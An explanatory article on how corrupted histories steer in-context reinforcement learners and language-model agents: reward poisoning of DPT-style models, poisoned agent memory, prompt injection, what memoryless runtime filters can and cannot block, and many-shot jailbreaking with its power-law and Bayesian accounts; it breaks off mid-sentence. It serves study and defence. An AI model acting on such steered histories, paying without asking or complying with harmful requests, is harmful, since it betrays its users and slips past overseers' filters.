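# How an environment can steer an in-context learner, and what runtime safety filters can catch

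## In-context learners, runtime filters and who writes the history

An in-context learner is a model with frozen weights whose behaviour changes with what its context holds. For example, the language model behind an assistant can plan a trip for one person and repair code for another because the text in its context differs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have built smaller models that go through a whole course of trial and error in context. This is convenient because nobody has to retrain the model, but it also gives anyone who can write into the context some influence over how the model acts.

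Developers who let an in-context learner send messages or move money can put a runtime filter in front of it, which allows, blocks or replaces proposed actions before they take effect. A simple filter checks each action on its own, but influence over the agent can build up across a long record of past events. The discussion below covers how far such a filter can contain an agent when someone else has written part of its record.

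### A policy that depends on its history

A policy gives the probability of each action. In textbook reinforcement learning, it depends only on the current state, π(a | s), and learning means changing the network's weights. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write the in-context version as π(a | s, H), where H is the history and the weights are fixed once pretraining ends. In their setting, H contains the states, actions, rewards and costs, in order, from every earlier episode and the current one so far. For an agent built on a language model, H also includes messages, tool results and anything the agent retrieves from memory.

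For a fixed history H, π(a | s, H) is an ordinary policy, a table from states to action probabilities. Replacing H with another history H′ changes the table, although the model's weights stay the same. In a made-up example, an assistant that receives an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier pays it without asking with probability 0.02 under H and 0.60 under H′. Anyone who can turn H into H′ can change the assistant's policy, and comparing the model file before and after would show no difference.

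Run and Ding (2026) turn this into a test in their survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. The test pairs one observation with two different contexts and measures the distance between the resulting action distributions. With total variation as the distance, the invoice example scores 0.58, while a model that ignores its context scores zero. To count a change as learning, Run and Ding also require that it go in the direction the evidence supports, so that the agent does better at its current task. Steering, which means changing a deployed agent's policy by controlling part of its history, only requires a change that suits the outsider.

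### Two ways to train an in-context learner

The usual sign that a model is doing reinforcement learning in context is that its performance rises as it accumulates information about the task. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this in-context improvement. There are two standard ways to train such models.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved each complete learning history, including the poor early episodes. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict each action from everything before it, minimising −log P(action | history, current observation). Because the source algorithm improves over the course of a history, accurate prediction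 requires the model to infer both how good the play has become and what the next improvement looks like. The model therefore learns to imitate the improvement. Placed in a new task with an empty context, it explores, finds the reward and gets better from episode to episode with no weight update. This requires a long enough context. In grid worlds with an invisible goal, near-optimal learning took a context of two to four episodes. The team also tried filling the context in advance with another policy's play, which ranged from near-random to near-expert. The model continued from the level of play it was given, and reached near-optimal play sooner when that level was higher. Outside data had therefore set the point from which the agent learned, although the experiment did not involve an attack.

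Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) without learning histories. Each training example consists of a query state, a dataset of interactions from some task, and the optimal action for that state in that task. The model learns to predict the action from the other two. The dataset can come from random play, an expert or another algorithm. At deployment, the model either starts with an empty dataset and fills it with its own experience, or acts immediately on a finished dataset, in which case someone else has written the entire history. In a grid world with goals not seen in training, DPT reached an average return of 61.5 using datasets of random play with an average total reward of 1.1. On bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs,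 DPT matched Thompson sampling, a classical method that draws a guess about the payoffs from its current beliefs and picks the best option under that guess.

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, if the trained model reproduces its pretraining distribution perfectly and the actions in its datasets depend only on what had been observed up to then. Under those assumptions, Bayes' rule would show how far one entry in the history moves the model. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested trained models against two consequences of the theorem. First, a Bayesian agent in a simple bandit should choose the same way whenever two histories carry the same evidence, for instance the same choices and payoffs in a different order. Second, its present action probabilities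 should equal the average of those it would hold after simulating its own future. DPT and two variants failed the first test in every setting. The variants also failed the second, which cannot be run on plain DPT because it predicts no rewards. Some of the failing models still got results close to those of Thompson sampling. The bandits were small, and a model can fail a test for exact Bayesian behaviour through modest deviations. Chen and colleagues do not discuss attackers, but their results mean that good average performance does not justify using Bayes' rule to compute the effect of a hostile history. The order of the entries may matter too.

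General-purpose language models are trained by next-word prediction and later fine-tuning, so whether they do the same thing has to be tested. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had language models attempt a task repeatedly, with all earlier attempts in the context and a number labelled as a reward beside each. On arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, the responses improved as the record grew. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards or shortened the context. The models had some help from the prompts, which included an instruction to explore or to build on the best attempts.

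Run and Ding count a language model as an in-context reinforcement learner only when it acts, receives feedback and decides differently afterwards. An agent whose next tool call depends on the result of the last one can meet this definition, but a chatbot that remembers a name does not. Steering requires only that the probability of an action depend on the history, whether or not that dependence counts as learning.

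### The filter in the loop

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines a filter for agents that use tools. Ray calls it a gate and traces it to what reinforcement-learning researchers call a shield. The agent reads the state and its history and proposes an action. The filter returns a verdict (allow, block or substitute) before the action takes effect, which matters because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The result of any allowed or substituted action enters the history, which the agent reads before making its next proposal. A refusal can also enter the history, so the filter contributes to the history too.

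A memoryless filter decides using only the proposed action and the current state it observes. A history-aware filter also keeps and uses a record of earlier actions or observations. Ray's gate is history-aware because it can use the effects already committed.

Ray also provides an example used throughout, an assistant that can send email and transfer money for its user and must follow three rules. Total transfers to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap. Emails containing personal data may go only to recipients on an approved list. After the user revokes access, the assistant must send nothing more. A program with the right records can check the cap and the revocation exactly. Deciding whether an email contains personal data depends on what the email means, so the filter needs a judge, which is a fallible classifier, often a language model, that estimates whether an action breaks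 a rule.

Suppose the cap is €500 and the assistant proposes two transfers of €300 to the same plumber on the same day. A filter that receives only the recipient and the amount allows both. If the state it observes also includes the day's running total, taken from a ledger that the assistant cannot edit, the same memoryless filter blocks the second transfer. The strength of a memoryless filter therefore depends a good deal on what the designer has put into the state.

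### Who writes the history

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied rewards longer than any other channel. For the payments assistant, rewards might be a user's rating, a flag that marks a task as complete or a score from an automatic evaluator. They alter the agent's estimate of which actions work. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, point out that false rewards can mislead an in-context learner after deployment because it is still running its learning algorithm and uses them as evidence, whereas a conventional deployed policy ignores rewards. Cost signals are similar. Moeini and colleagues trained agents that receive a cost after each action and try to keep the total within a budget set by the user, and those agents acted more boldly when the budget was larger. They did not test falsified costs, but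 an agent that receives falsely low costs would probably behave as though it had budget to spare.

Tool output is probably the easiest channel to reach. Anyone who knows the agent's address can email it, and anyone can publish a web page that it may open. This content changes the agent's estimate of the current state (who the supplier is, what is on the invoice) and of what its last action achieved.

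User turns are unusual because they are meant to change the agent's behaviour. They become a steering channel when the person typing is not the person whose money is at stake, or when the user pastes in material that someone else prepared. Long runs of examples in a prompt can also shift a model's behaviour.

Retrieved memory can carry one of these influences into later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an attacker who can add text to a single tool result in a single session, with no access to the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. The altered result becomes part of that session's record, and the agent may store it and retrieve it long afterwards. The attacker doesn't need to break into the memory software, because agents save corrupted tool inputs during normal operation, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*,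 Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identified four channels through which agent memory is written. Agents that wrote and retrieved memory more aggressively were easier to exploit, and existing defences against prompt injection did not cover this kind of attack.

In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved the false memory in 94 to 98% of cases when their later task was close to the attacker's goal, but in only 13 to 18% when it was remote from that goal. Once retrieved on a related task, the memory affected behaviour in 60% of tests for the most resistant model and 89% for the least. Success rates for the whole attack were lower and varied widely. When a separate memory manager did the retrieval, they were 3 to 66% on related agent tasks and at most 5% on unrelated ones. A false note about a supplier will therefore mostly have no effect until the assistant has to deal with that supplier,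 which is when it does damage.

All of these channels reach the model through a context manager, which Run and Ding treat as separate from the model. It selects, compresses and drops material to fit a limited context window. An entry can therefore affect the model by displacing other material, even if its own content has no effect.

### Experience and instructions

Most public discussion of hostile text in an agent's context concerns prompt injection, where somebody plants an explicit instruction in a document or web page and the agent obeys it. Experience or examples can steer a model without any instruction, because the model draws its own conclusions from the actions and outcomes recorded in its history. Laskin and colleagues filled the context in advance with only observations, actions and rewards, and this still changed how the agent played. Song and colleagues draw a similar distinction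 between methods that use written feedback as a new explicit instruction and their own, which gives the model a number from which it has to infer what a better answer would be.

A scanner that searches incoming text for commands can find an injected instruction, but it may miss a run of falsified payment confirmations, because each entry may look like an ordinary record and the entries influence the model by accumulating. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a false memory may begin as an injected instruction to remember something and later work as a plain belief about the world. *Hidden in Memory* uses the term "contextual assimilation" for the main failure it reports, in which the model absorbs the false memory while still appearing to satisfy the user's harmless request.

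An agent's proposed action does not show what influenced it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the instruction text were identical, but the instruction came from the trusted user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. Anything that examines the action alone must score 0.5, or chance, at picking out the unauthorised case. Judges that also received the context, including the history that distinguished the two cases, scored 0.561 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.967 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

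### Notice the shift, or stop the harm?

A memoryless filter can prevent some harms without detecting that the policy has shifted. The argument is elementary and does not come from the papers above. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the filter allows in state s. Whatever the history H contains, and whatever policy results from it, the agent executes either an action in A(s) or nothing, so it cannot cause a harm that consists in executing an action outside A(s). For example, a €500 cap blocks a single transfer of €600 whether the assistant proposed it through an honest mistake, on an injected order or after months of doctored feedback. This holds for every possible history, provided that the filter's rule is right and nobody has tampered with the state it observes.

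Steering can also shift probability among the actions in A(s). Suppose the assistant used to ask its user before paying anyone new, and now sends €499 to a new recipient every morning. Each transfer complies with the cap, so the filter allows it, as it would have before the shift. The rules may be incomplete, and a limit on new recipients would catch these transfers. Or the harm may lie in how often the assistant pays, in what order, or on whose behalf, which no single proposal shows. In that case, the filter needs more than the proposal and the current state, possibly evidence that the policy has changed. Such evidence is hard to use because an in-context learner's policy is supposed to change.

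## How corrupted rewards change an in-context learner's choices

False rewards can move an in-context learner from one permitted action to another, because the learner uses rewards as evidence about its task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes transformers like DPT as sampling a whole task from the posterior p(τ | D), the probability of each task τ given the history D, and then acting on that task. The environment returns a reward only for the chosen action, and that reward enters the history, so the model's current guess about the task determines what evidence it collects next.

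False rewards shift the posterior. By Bayes' rule, p(τ | D) is proportional to p(τ) times the probability of each recorded reward under τ, so a false reward adds one more factor to the product, and that factor can have a large effect. Suppose honest rewards scatter around an action's mean with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the mean is either 0.7 or 0.3. An honest reward of 0.7 favours the higher value by a factor of about 2.4. A false reward of −0.3 favours the lower value by a factor of about 35, enough to cancel four honest rewards of 0.7. This calculation assumes exact Bayesian inference that gives no probability to tampering. Chen and colleagues found that trained models only approximate this.

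### Two actions that the filter allows

Suppose the payments assistant receives a small invoice from a new supplier. It can ask its user first or pay at once, and the filter allows both. The user's ratings serve as rewards, and their true averages are 0.7 after asking and 0.4 after paying at once. Now someone lowers 40% of the ratings that follow asking by 1 and leaves everything else alone. The average that the assistant sees for asking becomes

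0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × (0.7 − 1) = 0.3.

This is below 0.4, so an assistant that compares averages starts paying without asking. Each of these payments passes the filter, although a statistical test might detect the change in behaviour.

The general condition is short. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true means of the better and the worse action, ε the share of the better action's rewards that someone alters, and δ the size of the cut. The observed mean of the better action is (1 − ε)μ₁ + ε(μ₁ − δ), which simplifies to μ₁ − εδ. The learner switches when this drops below μ₂, that is, when

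εδ > μ₁ − μ₂.

The share times the shift has to exceed the gap, as it does here (0.4 × 1 > 0.3). With a shift of 1, any share above 30% would be enough, and with a share of 40%, any shift above 0.75 would be. If the attacker also raises rewards for the worse action, the two effects add up, so smaller changes are enough.

More data does not fix this. Noise in honest ratings averages out, but the bias εδ is just as large after a thousand ratings as after fifty. The switch can also keep the assistant from getting the evidence that would reverse it. Suppose the tampering stops after 30 ratings for asking, which average 0.3. Eleven honest ratings averaging 0.7 would lift asking above 0.4 again. An assistant that always takes the action with the higher average would never receive them because it has stopped asking, but one that still occasionally asks would recover.

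A more careful learner might compare medians instead of averages. If every rating for asking were exactly 0.7 or −0.3, the median would stay at 0.7 and the learner would not switch. With ordinary random scatter of 0.3, however, the median falls to about 0.42, barely above the 0.40 for paying at once. DPT also does more than compare averages. Lee and colleagues found that it hedged against actions with few samples and beat a rule that picks the highest average. Hedging protects it from unlucky samples, which are a different problem from a consistent bias.

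### An attacker with a budget

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested how far a trained attacker can push DPT. They used Huber's contamination model from robust statistics. At each step, the agent observes

r̃ = r† with probability ε, and r̃ = r̄ otherwise,

where r̄ is the true reward and r† is the attacker's replacement. The attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward before choosing r†. The agent sees only r̃, and nothing marks which rewards are false.

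The attacker minimises the agent's true total reward, but pays a penalty for large changes. In symbols, it maximises

E[−Σ r̄] − λ · max(0, ‖shift‖ − B),

plus a similar penalty on the variance of the false rewards. Here ‖shift‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of average shifts, with one entry per action, B is the budget and λ is 10. The budget is soft, since the attacker can exceed it at a price. It limits how much the attacker changes the average reward of each action, while ε limits how often it gets to act.

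The main test used bandits with five arms, or options. Each arm's mean reward came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with noise of 0.3, and each run lasted 500 steps. The main results use ε = 0.4 and B = 3. These values give the attacker a lot of power. By using its whole budget on one arm, it could lower that arm's observed mean by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the gap between any two arms' true means.

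The team measured regret, the total true reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167 over 500 steps, because the best of five such arms averages 5/6 and a random one averages 1/2.

| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against it | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
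| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |
| Adversarially trained DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |

DPT's regret rose fivefold and Thompson sampling's nearly elevenfold. Corruption-robust UCB discards the highest and lowest rewards for each arm before averaging, then adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often. This method helped only a little, perhaps because trimming for 40% contamination leaves only the middle fifth of the data. The team tuned both robust baselines, which had done worse in their published form.

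Plain DPT's regret rose steadily with the share of false rewards. It was 12 without an attack, but with attackers trained against the adversarially trained model it was 22 at 10% contamination, 35 at 20% and 62 at 40%. Transformers trained by Algorithm Distillation behaved somewhat like the algorithm they imitated. Under the attacker aimed at DPT, a model distilled from Thompson sampling had a regret of 84.5, compared with 97.8 for Thompson sampling itself. Models distilled from the corruption-robust algorithm did slightly better than plain DPT.

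### Training against the attacker

The adversarially trained model in the last row begins as an ordinary DPT. In each round of extra training, it plays 500 steps in each of 200 bandits while attackers corrupt its rewards. The attackers then update by reinforcement learning to do more damage within their budget, and the transformer updates by supervised learning to predict the truly best arm from the corrupted history. The bandit experiments ran 20 rounds. Regret rose in the first few rounds as the attackers improved, then fell as the model adjusted. The team tested the model against attackers trained on a copy from a different run, so that it wouldn't face attackers it had trained against.

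Sasnauskas and colleagues interpret the result as posterior sampling with a corrected posterior. In the two-action example, a learner that expects 40% of an arm's rewards to be 1 too low could see six ratings near 0.7 and four near −0.3, infer that the honest ratings average 0.7, and keep asking. The correction works only if the false rewards form a pattern that the learner can distinguish from honest rewards.

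Adversarial training gained almost nothing when the model was trained and tested with a budget of 1. The adversarially trained model had a regret of 29.3 under its own attacker, compared with 31.6 for plain DPT and 30.1 for Thompson sampling under theirs. This is probably because smaller shifts in reward look more like ordinary noise. Adversarial training helped most against attacks that were large enough to be recognisable, but it gave no advantage against random corruption at the larger budget, as the table shows.

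Training against an attacker also helps the learner withstand attacks that differ from the one used in training. At budget 3, its regret stayed between 24 and 30 under attackers trained against five other algorithms. Training on random corruption instead worked worse, leaving regret at about 40 under the attacker aimed at DPT.

The team also tested ten-armed bandits in which every arm's reward depends on the same two hidden numbers. Under attack, the adversarially trained model's regret was about 2.5, compared with 71 for plain DPT and 35 for both a standard linear algorithm and its robust variant. Without an attack, all four had regret between 2.9 and 3.9. Shared structure should make false rewards easier to detect, because rewards from one arm can be checked against rewards from the others. Plain DPT had trained on the same structure and still did worst under attack, so training on the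 structure was not enough without also training against an attacker.

### Attackers that watch the agent

The attackers described so far all apply a fixed shift to each arm's rewards. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's past actions and true rewards, and changes its replacement rewards as the agent responds. Sasnauskas and colleagues built one from the same kind of transformer as the agent.

Against an adaptive attacker, the model trained on fixed attackers had a regret of 88.1, with a 95% interval of ±20. This was close to Thompson sampling's 90.2 and corruption-robust UCB's 85.1, so the training gave more or less no protection. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret to 37.1, but regret without any attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3 (though with a wide interval), and regret against fixed attackers rose from 22.8 to 38.0. The team calls the loss against fixed attackers quite small,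 but it is small only compared with the 51-point improvement against adaptive ones. A developer would have to guess which sort of attacker to prepare for. Training on a mixture might reduce the trade-off, but the team left that for future work.

A more basic limitation is that training requires an oracle to supply the best action for every case. This is trivial in a simulated bandit, where the true means are known, but for a payments assistant, somebody would have to know the right decision in a large number of simulated cases. When the team replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. They suggest training on recorded data with simulated attackers, but this would still require near-optimal actions.

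### Gridworld and 3D results

Bandits have no states to move through, so the experiments also included two navigation tasks, with fixed attackers only. The first is a five-by-five grid with two hidden goals, worth 1 and 2 points per step, and the learner has 200 steps to find and use them. Plain DPT earned 306.8 points on average without interference and 143.5 under an attacker trained against it. The adversarially trained model earned 267.4 and 242.2. Its score without interference was about 13% lower than plain DPT's, but it lost much less under attack. Natural policy gradient, a conventional learning algorithm, earned 241.7 without interference and 228.9 under attack, but only after 100 episodes of practice in the same grid.

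An altered reward can mislead a learner without making any action look worse than it is. In one run from the middle of training, an altered reward made the better goal appear to give a reward of 3, a value that never appeared in DPT's pretraining, and the agent settled in a low-reward cell. Comparing averages, as in the two-action example, would have predicted that the agent would choose the better goal, since the false reward made that goal look even better. After another round of training, the model ignored the same false reward.

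In the second task, the agent sees small images of a 3D room and must find which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. Plain DPT's score fell from 110.0 to 70.2 under its own attacker, and the adversarially trained model's from 112.7 to 104.8. The intervals are about 15 to 24 points either way, so the small differences mean little, but plain DPT's drop is clear.

### Forcing a chosen policy

In these experiments, the attacker only wants the agent to do badly. Someone who steers a payments assistant more likely wants a specific action, such as paying without asking. Older theoretical work covers this goal for conventional learners. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists studies going back to 2018 in which false rewards led bandit algorithms to choose a target arm more often.

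Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the changes have to be for Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The attacker may alter every reward by up to Δ. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agent still ends up with the right policy if

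Δ < ½(1 − γ) × (smallest gap in Q between the best and next-best action in any state).

They also proved that the attacker can impose its target policy in all but a finite number of rounds if

Δ > ½(1 + γ) × (largest gap in Q that the attacker has to overturn).

If the payments example is treated as a single state with a gap of 0.3, both thresholds are 0.15 when γ = 0. This agrees with the earlier condition, because an attacker who can alter every reward can lower one action's reward by 0.15 and raise the other's by the same amount. When γ = 0.9, the thresholds are 0.015 and 0.285, and the theorems do not determine what happens between them. Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin.

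They also compared fixed and adaptive attackers. Their fixed attack can take exponentially longer as the number of states grows. An adaptive attacker, which watches the agent's Q-table, can finish in polynomial time if it targets few states and is allowed to make larger changes.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, explain why a good learner is easy to steer. The attacker presents the agent with a false environment in which the target policy is best by some margin m. Any learner with low regret will find the best policy in the environment it experiences, and here that is the attacker's. The expected number of steps on which the agent departs from the target is at most

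(μ_max / m) × (expected regret + 2‖V‖),

where μ_max is a state frequency of at most 1 and ‖V‖ is the largest absolute value that the target policy assigns to a state. For a learner whose regret grows more slowly than time, the share of departures goes to zero. The attacker's average cost can go to zero too. If the rewards for the target actions were left as they are, there would be nothing to alter once the agent complied. In the payments example, the attacker only changes ratings that follow asking, and the assistant soon stops asking.

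This attacker knows the true environment but not the agent's algorithm. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that changing rewards can make any target policy optimal, though the necessary changes may be large. Changing the dynamics, or what happens after each action, does not always work. In their four-state simulation, attacks on the dynamics became impossible once the attacker required the target policy to beat the alternatives by a margin above 0.85. They describe dynamics as the more natural target in conversational agents, because the state is the conversation so far. In an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) found that changing rewards and dynamics together requires less tampering, and extended the results to learners that discount future rewards, such as Q-learning.

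Some environments resist attacks that make only small total changes to rewards, even when the learner has no defence. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed how to identify them among linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of the state and action. They call an environment attackable if, for any learner whose average regret vanishes, an attacker can impose the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total change to rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. To test this, they compute the largest margin the target policy could have if rewards were altered within a size limit, with those for the policy's own actions left unchanged. The environment is attackable exactly when this margin is positive.

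Suppose the features of one action lie exactly halfway between those of two others. Under any linear reward, its reward is the average of theirs, so it can never be strictly the best, and an attacker can't make a learner that fits a linear model prefer it with only a little corruption. Independent arms lack this protection. When each state and action has its own feature, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues. They also tested the criterion on linear approximations of more complex environments, where it separated the vulnerable from the robust ones. They warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original environments, which are often not linear.

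### From learning algorithms to frozen weights

These theorems concern algorithms with known update rules or a proven bound on regret, and a pretrained transformer has neither by default. Many of the guarantees also hold only in the long run, whereas the bandit model of Sasnauskas and colleagues had a context of 500 steps. The regret guarantees of Lee and colleagues would allow the result on low-regret learners to apply to DPT, but they depend on near-perfect pretraining. An observed reward of 3 was enough to take the gridworld agent outside what its pretraining covered.

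One conclusion does carry over, though the simple argument for it is not in these papers. If false rewards produce a history that a genuine task τ′ could just as well have produced, a model with frozen weights must act as it would in τ′. The better it is at τ′, the more reliably it does what the attacker wants. Adversarial training cannot remove this weakness without making the model worse at the real τ′. But the attacker has to control enough of the rewards to imitate τ′ convincingly. If the attacker controls only 40% of them, the resulting mixture of true and false rewards often won't look like any genuine task, and adversarial training exploits that difference.

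It is less clear whether language models respond to false rewards in the same way. Song and colleagues found that their models did worse when rewards were removed from the context, so rewards do influence them. But *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the arms' labels can override the rewards. In a noiseless three-armed bandit, changing only the labels took language models from near-optimal to near-worst-case behaviour. A label that suggests a safe choice might make an assistant harder to steer through its ratings, but an attacker who can choose the labels might not need to corrupt the ratings. That paper's experiments used a simple synthetic task and did not include false rewards.

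The experiments on DPT did not test the policy-forcing theory, because Sasnauskas and colleagues did not try to make a pretrained transformer follow a chosen policy. They corrupted only rewards, not cost signals, though false cost signals could mislead a filter as well as the agent. They also did not put a filter in front of the agent. A filter that allowed all five arms would never have intervened, so it would not have changed their bandit results. A filter that blocked some arms would have limited the agent's choices, and its refusals could have entered the history as further evidence.

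## How accumulated examples change a language model's behaviour

A language model can pick up a behaviour from examples without any reward. If its context shows an assistant answering forty questions in rhyme, the forty-first answer will probably rhyme too. This is ordinary in-context learning, and people rely on it whenever they show a model a few samples of the output they want. With enough examples, it also works for behaviour that developers trained the model to avoid.

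### The power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) put up to hundreds of examples of undesirable behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, in a model's context and tested whether it would continue the pattern. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to elicit malign personality traits from all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the examples filled nearly 70,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

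A count of harmful answers stays at zero while the underlying probability is small, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability directly. They found that

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K,

where C sets the height of the curve, α how quickly it falls, and K a floor. Take a made-up curve with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The typical probability of the harmful response is 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 13.5% after sixteen and 37% after sixty-four. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the quantity on the left.

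The same kind of curve also described harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and commonsense questions. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that one mechanism produces both kinds of learning, which could make it difficult to remove the harmful kind without damaging the useful kind. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because the team also found two different mechanisms that produce power laws in a simplified model. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples.

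### Attempts to flatten the curve

A defence can raise C, which makes the behaviour less likely at the start, or lower α, which slows the learning. Raising C only delays the behaviour. In the made-up curve, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples, but a long context window may have room for them.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, by supervised learning or reinforcement learning, raised the starting point but did not change the exponent. They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples, and found the same result in tests with up to thirty. They also tried two defences that add text to the context. With 205 examples and requests involving deception, demonstrations of refusal reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while written warnings reduced it to 2%. They did not measure how much the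 warnings interfere with legitimate use.

These results are on models from 2023. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a better result from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed the assistant recovering after a long run of bad examples. The untuned model was highly susceptible at 48 examples, about the most that fit in its 8,192-token window. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the harmful answers and flattened the slope, which went from clearly negative to roughly zero on one dataset of insults. The tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the untuned one.

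The two findings may be compatible, because a model may learn to resist runs of the lengths it has seen without learning to resist longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on runs of 8 to 65 examples and tested on up to 48, which is within the training range. Anil and colleagues tested at three times their training length. On one set of harmful requests, where adding examples still had some effect, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples if its context window were four times as long.

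Newer models vary in how they respond to harmful examples. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with up to 128 examples. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B (released in 2026) complied with more harmful requests as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, complied at a low rate throughout. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained it against this kind of attack. A model can therefore resist the attack at the lengths they tested, but newer models do not always do so. They did not test closed models.

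### Adding up the odds

A Bayesian account explains why a behaviour can stay invisible through a hundred examples and then appear quite suddenly. It treats the model as uncertain about what sort of text it is continuing. One possibility is a conversation in which the assistant behaves as trained, and another is one in which it behaves badly. Each example is evidence about which it is. With odds defined as p/(1 − p),

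log odds after n examples = prior log odds + evidence from each example, added up.

Evidence measured with the natural logarithm is in units called nats. An example that provides 0.1 nats of evidence for the bad behaviour multiplies its odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the example is only about 10% more likely under the bad behaviour than under the good. Suppose the prior odds of the bad behaviour are one in a million, a log odds of −13.8, and every example adds 0.1.

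| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | −8.8 | 0.015% |
| 100 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| 116 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 138 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 160 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 200 | 6.2 | 99.8% |

Each example adds the same amount of evidence, yet the probability of the behaviour rises from 10% to 90% over a span of about 44 examples. A developer who tests the model with 50 examples would see the behaviour about once in 6,700 attempts, and might reasonably conclude the model is safe.

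In this account, safety training changes the prior. If it makes the behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start, the model needs another 6.9 nats of evidence and reaches even odds after 207 examples instead of 138. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples their probability still rose close to 1.

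Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same idea into a theorem. They write the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight w and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − w. If text from the bad component favours it over the good one by at least β nats per sentence on average, then some prompt of length

(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

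brings the model's expected behaviour to within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With w at one in a million, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 175 sentences. Length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so making a behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only modestly. The theorem does not apply if w is exactly zero, but training that merely suppresses a behaviour leaves w above zero.

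### How far the assumptions hold

Splitting a distribution into two components assumes very little, because any distribution can be split that way. The stronger assumption is that the bad component stays bad and distinguishable however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues can relax this assumption to let the evidence per sentence shrink as a power law, but the evidence can't run out.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Text from this copy tipped the chat model into bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the fitted theory predicted. Their estimates of β ran from 5 to 20 nats per sentence, at least fifty times the 0.1 in the worked example. How quickly a model tips therefore depends heavily on the kind of evidence, and the figure of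 138 examples is only illustrative. They also found preliminary signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinguishable. If so, the higher β offsets part of the benefit of the lower w.

Real conversations also differ from the simple sum because the model's own replies enter its history. While the model is still behaving well, those replies count as evidence for the good component. Wolf and colleagues proved that their method then needs more hostile text the more the model has written.

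The assumption that examples add evidence at a constant rate looks wrong for real models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used

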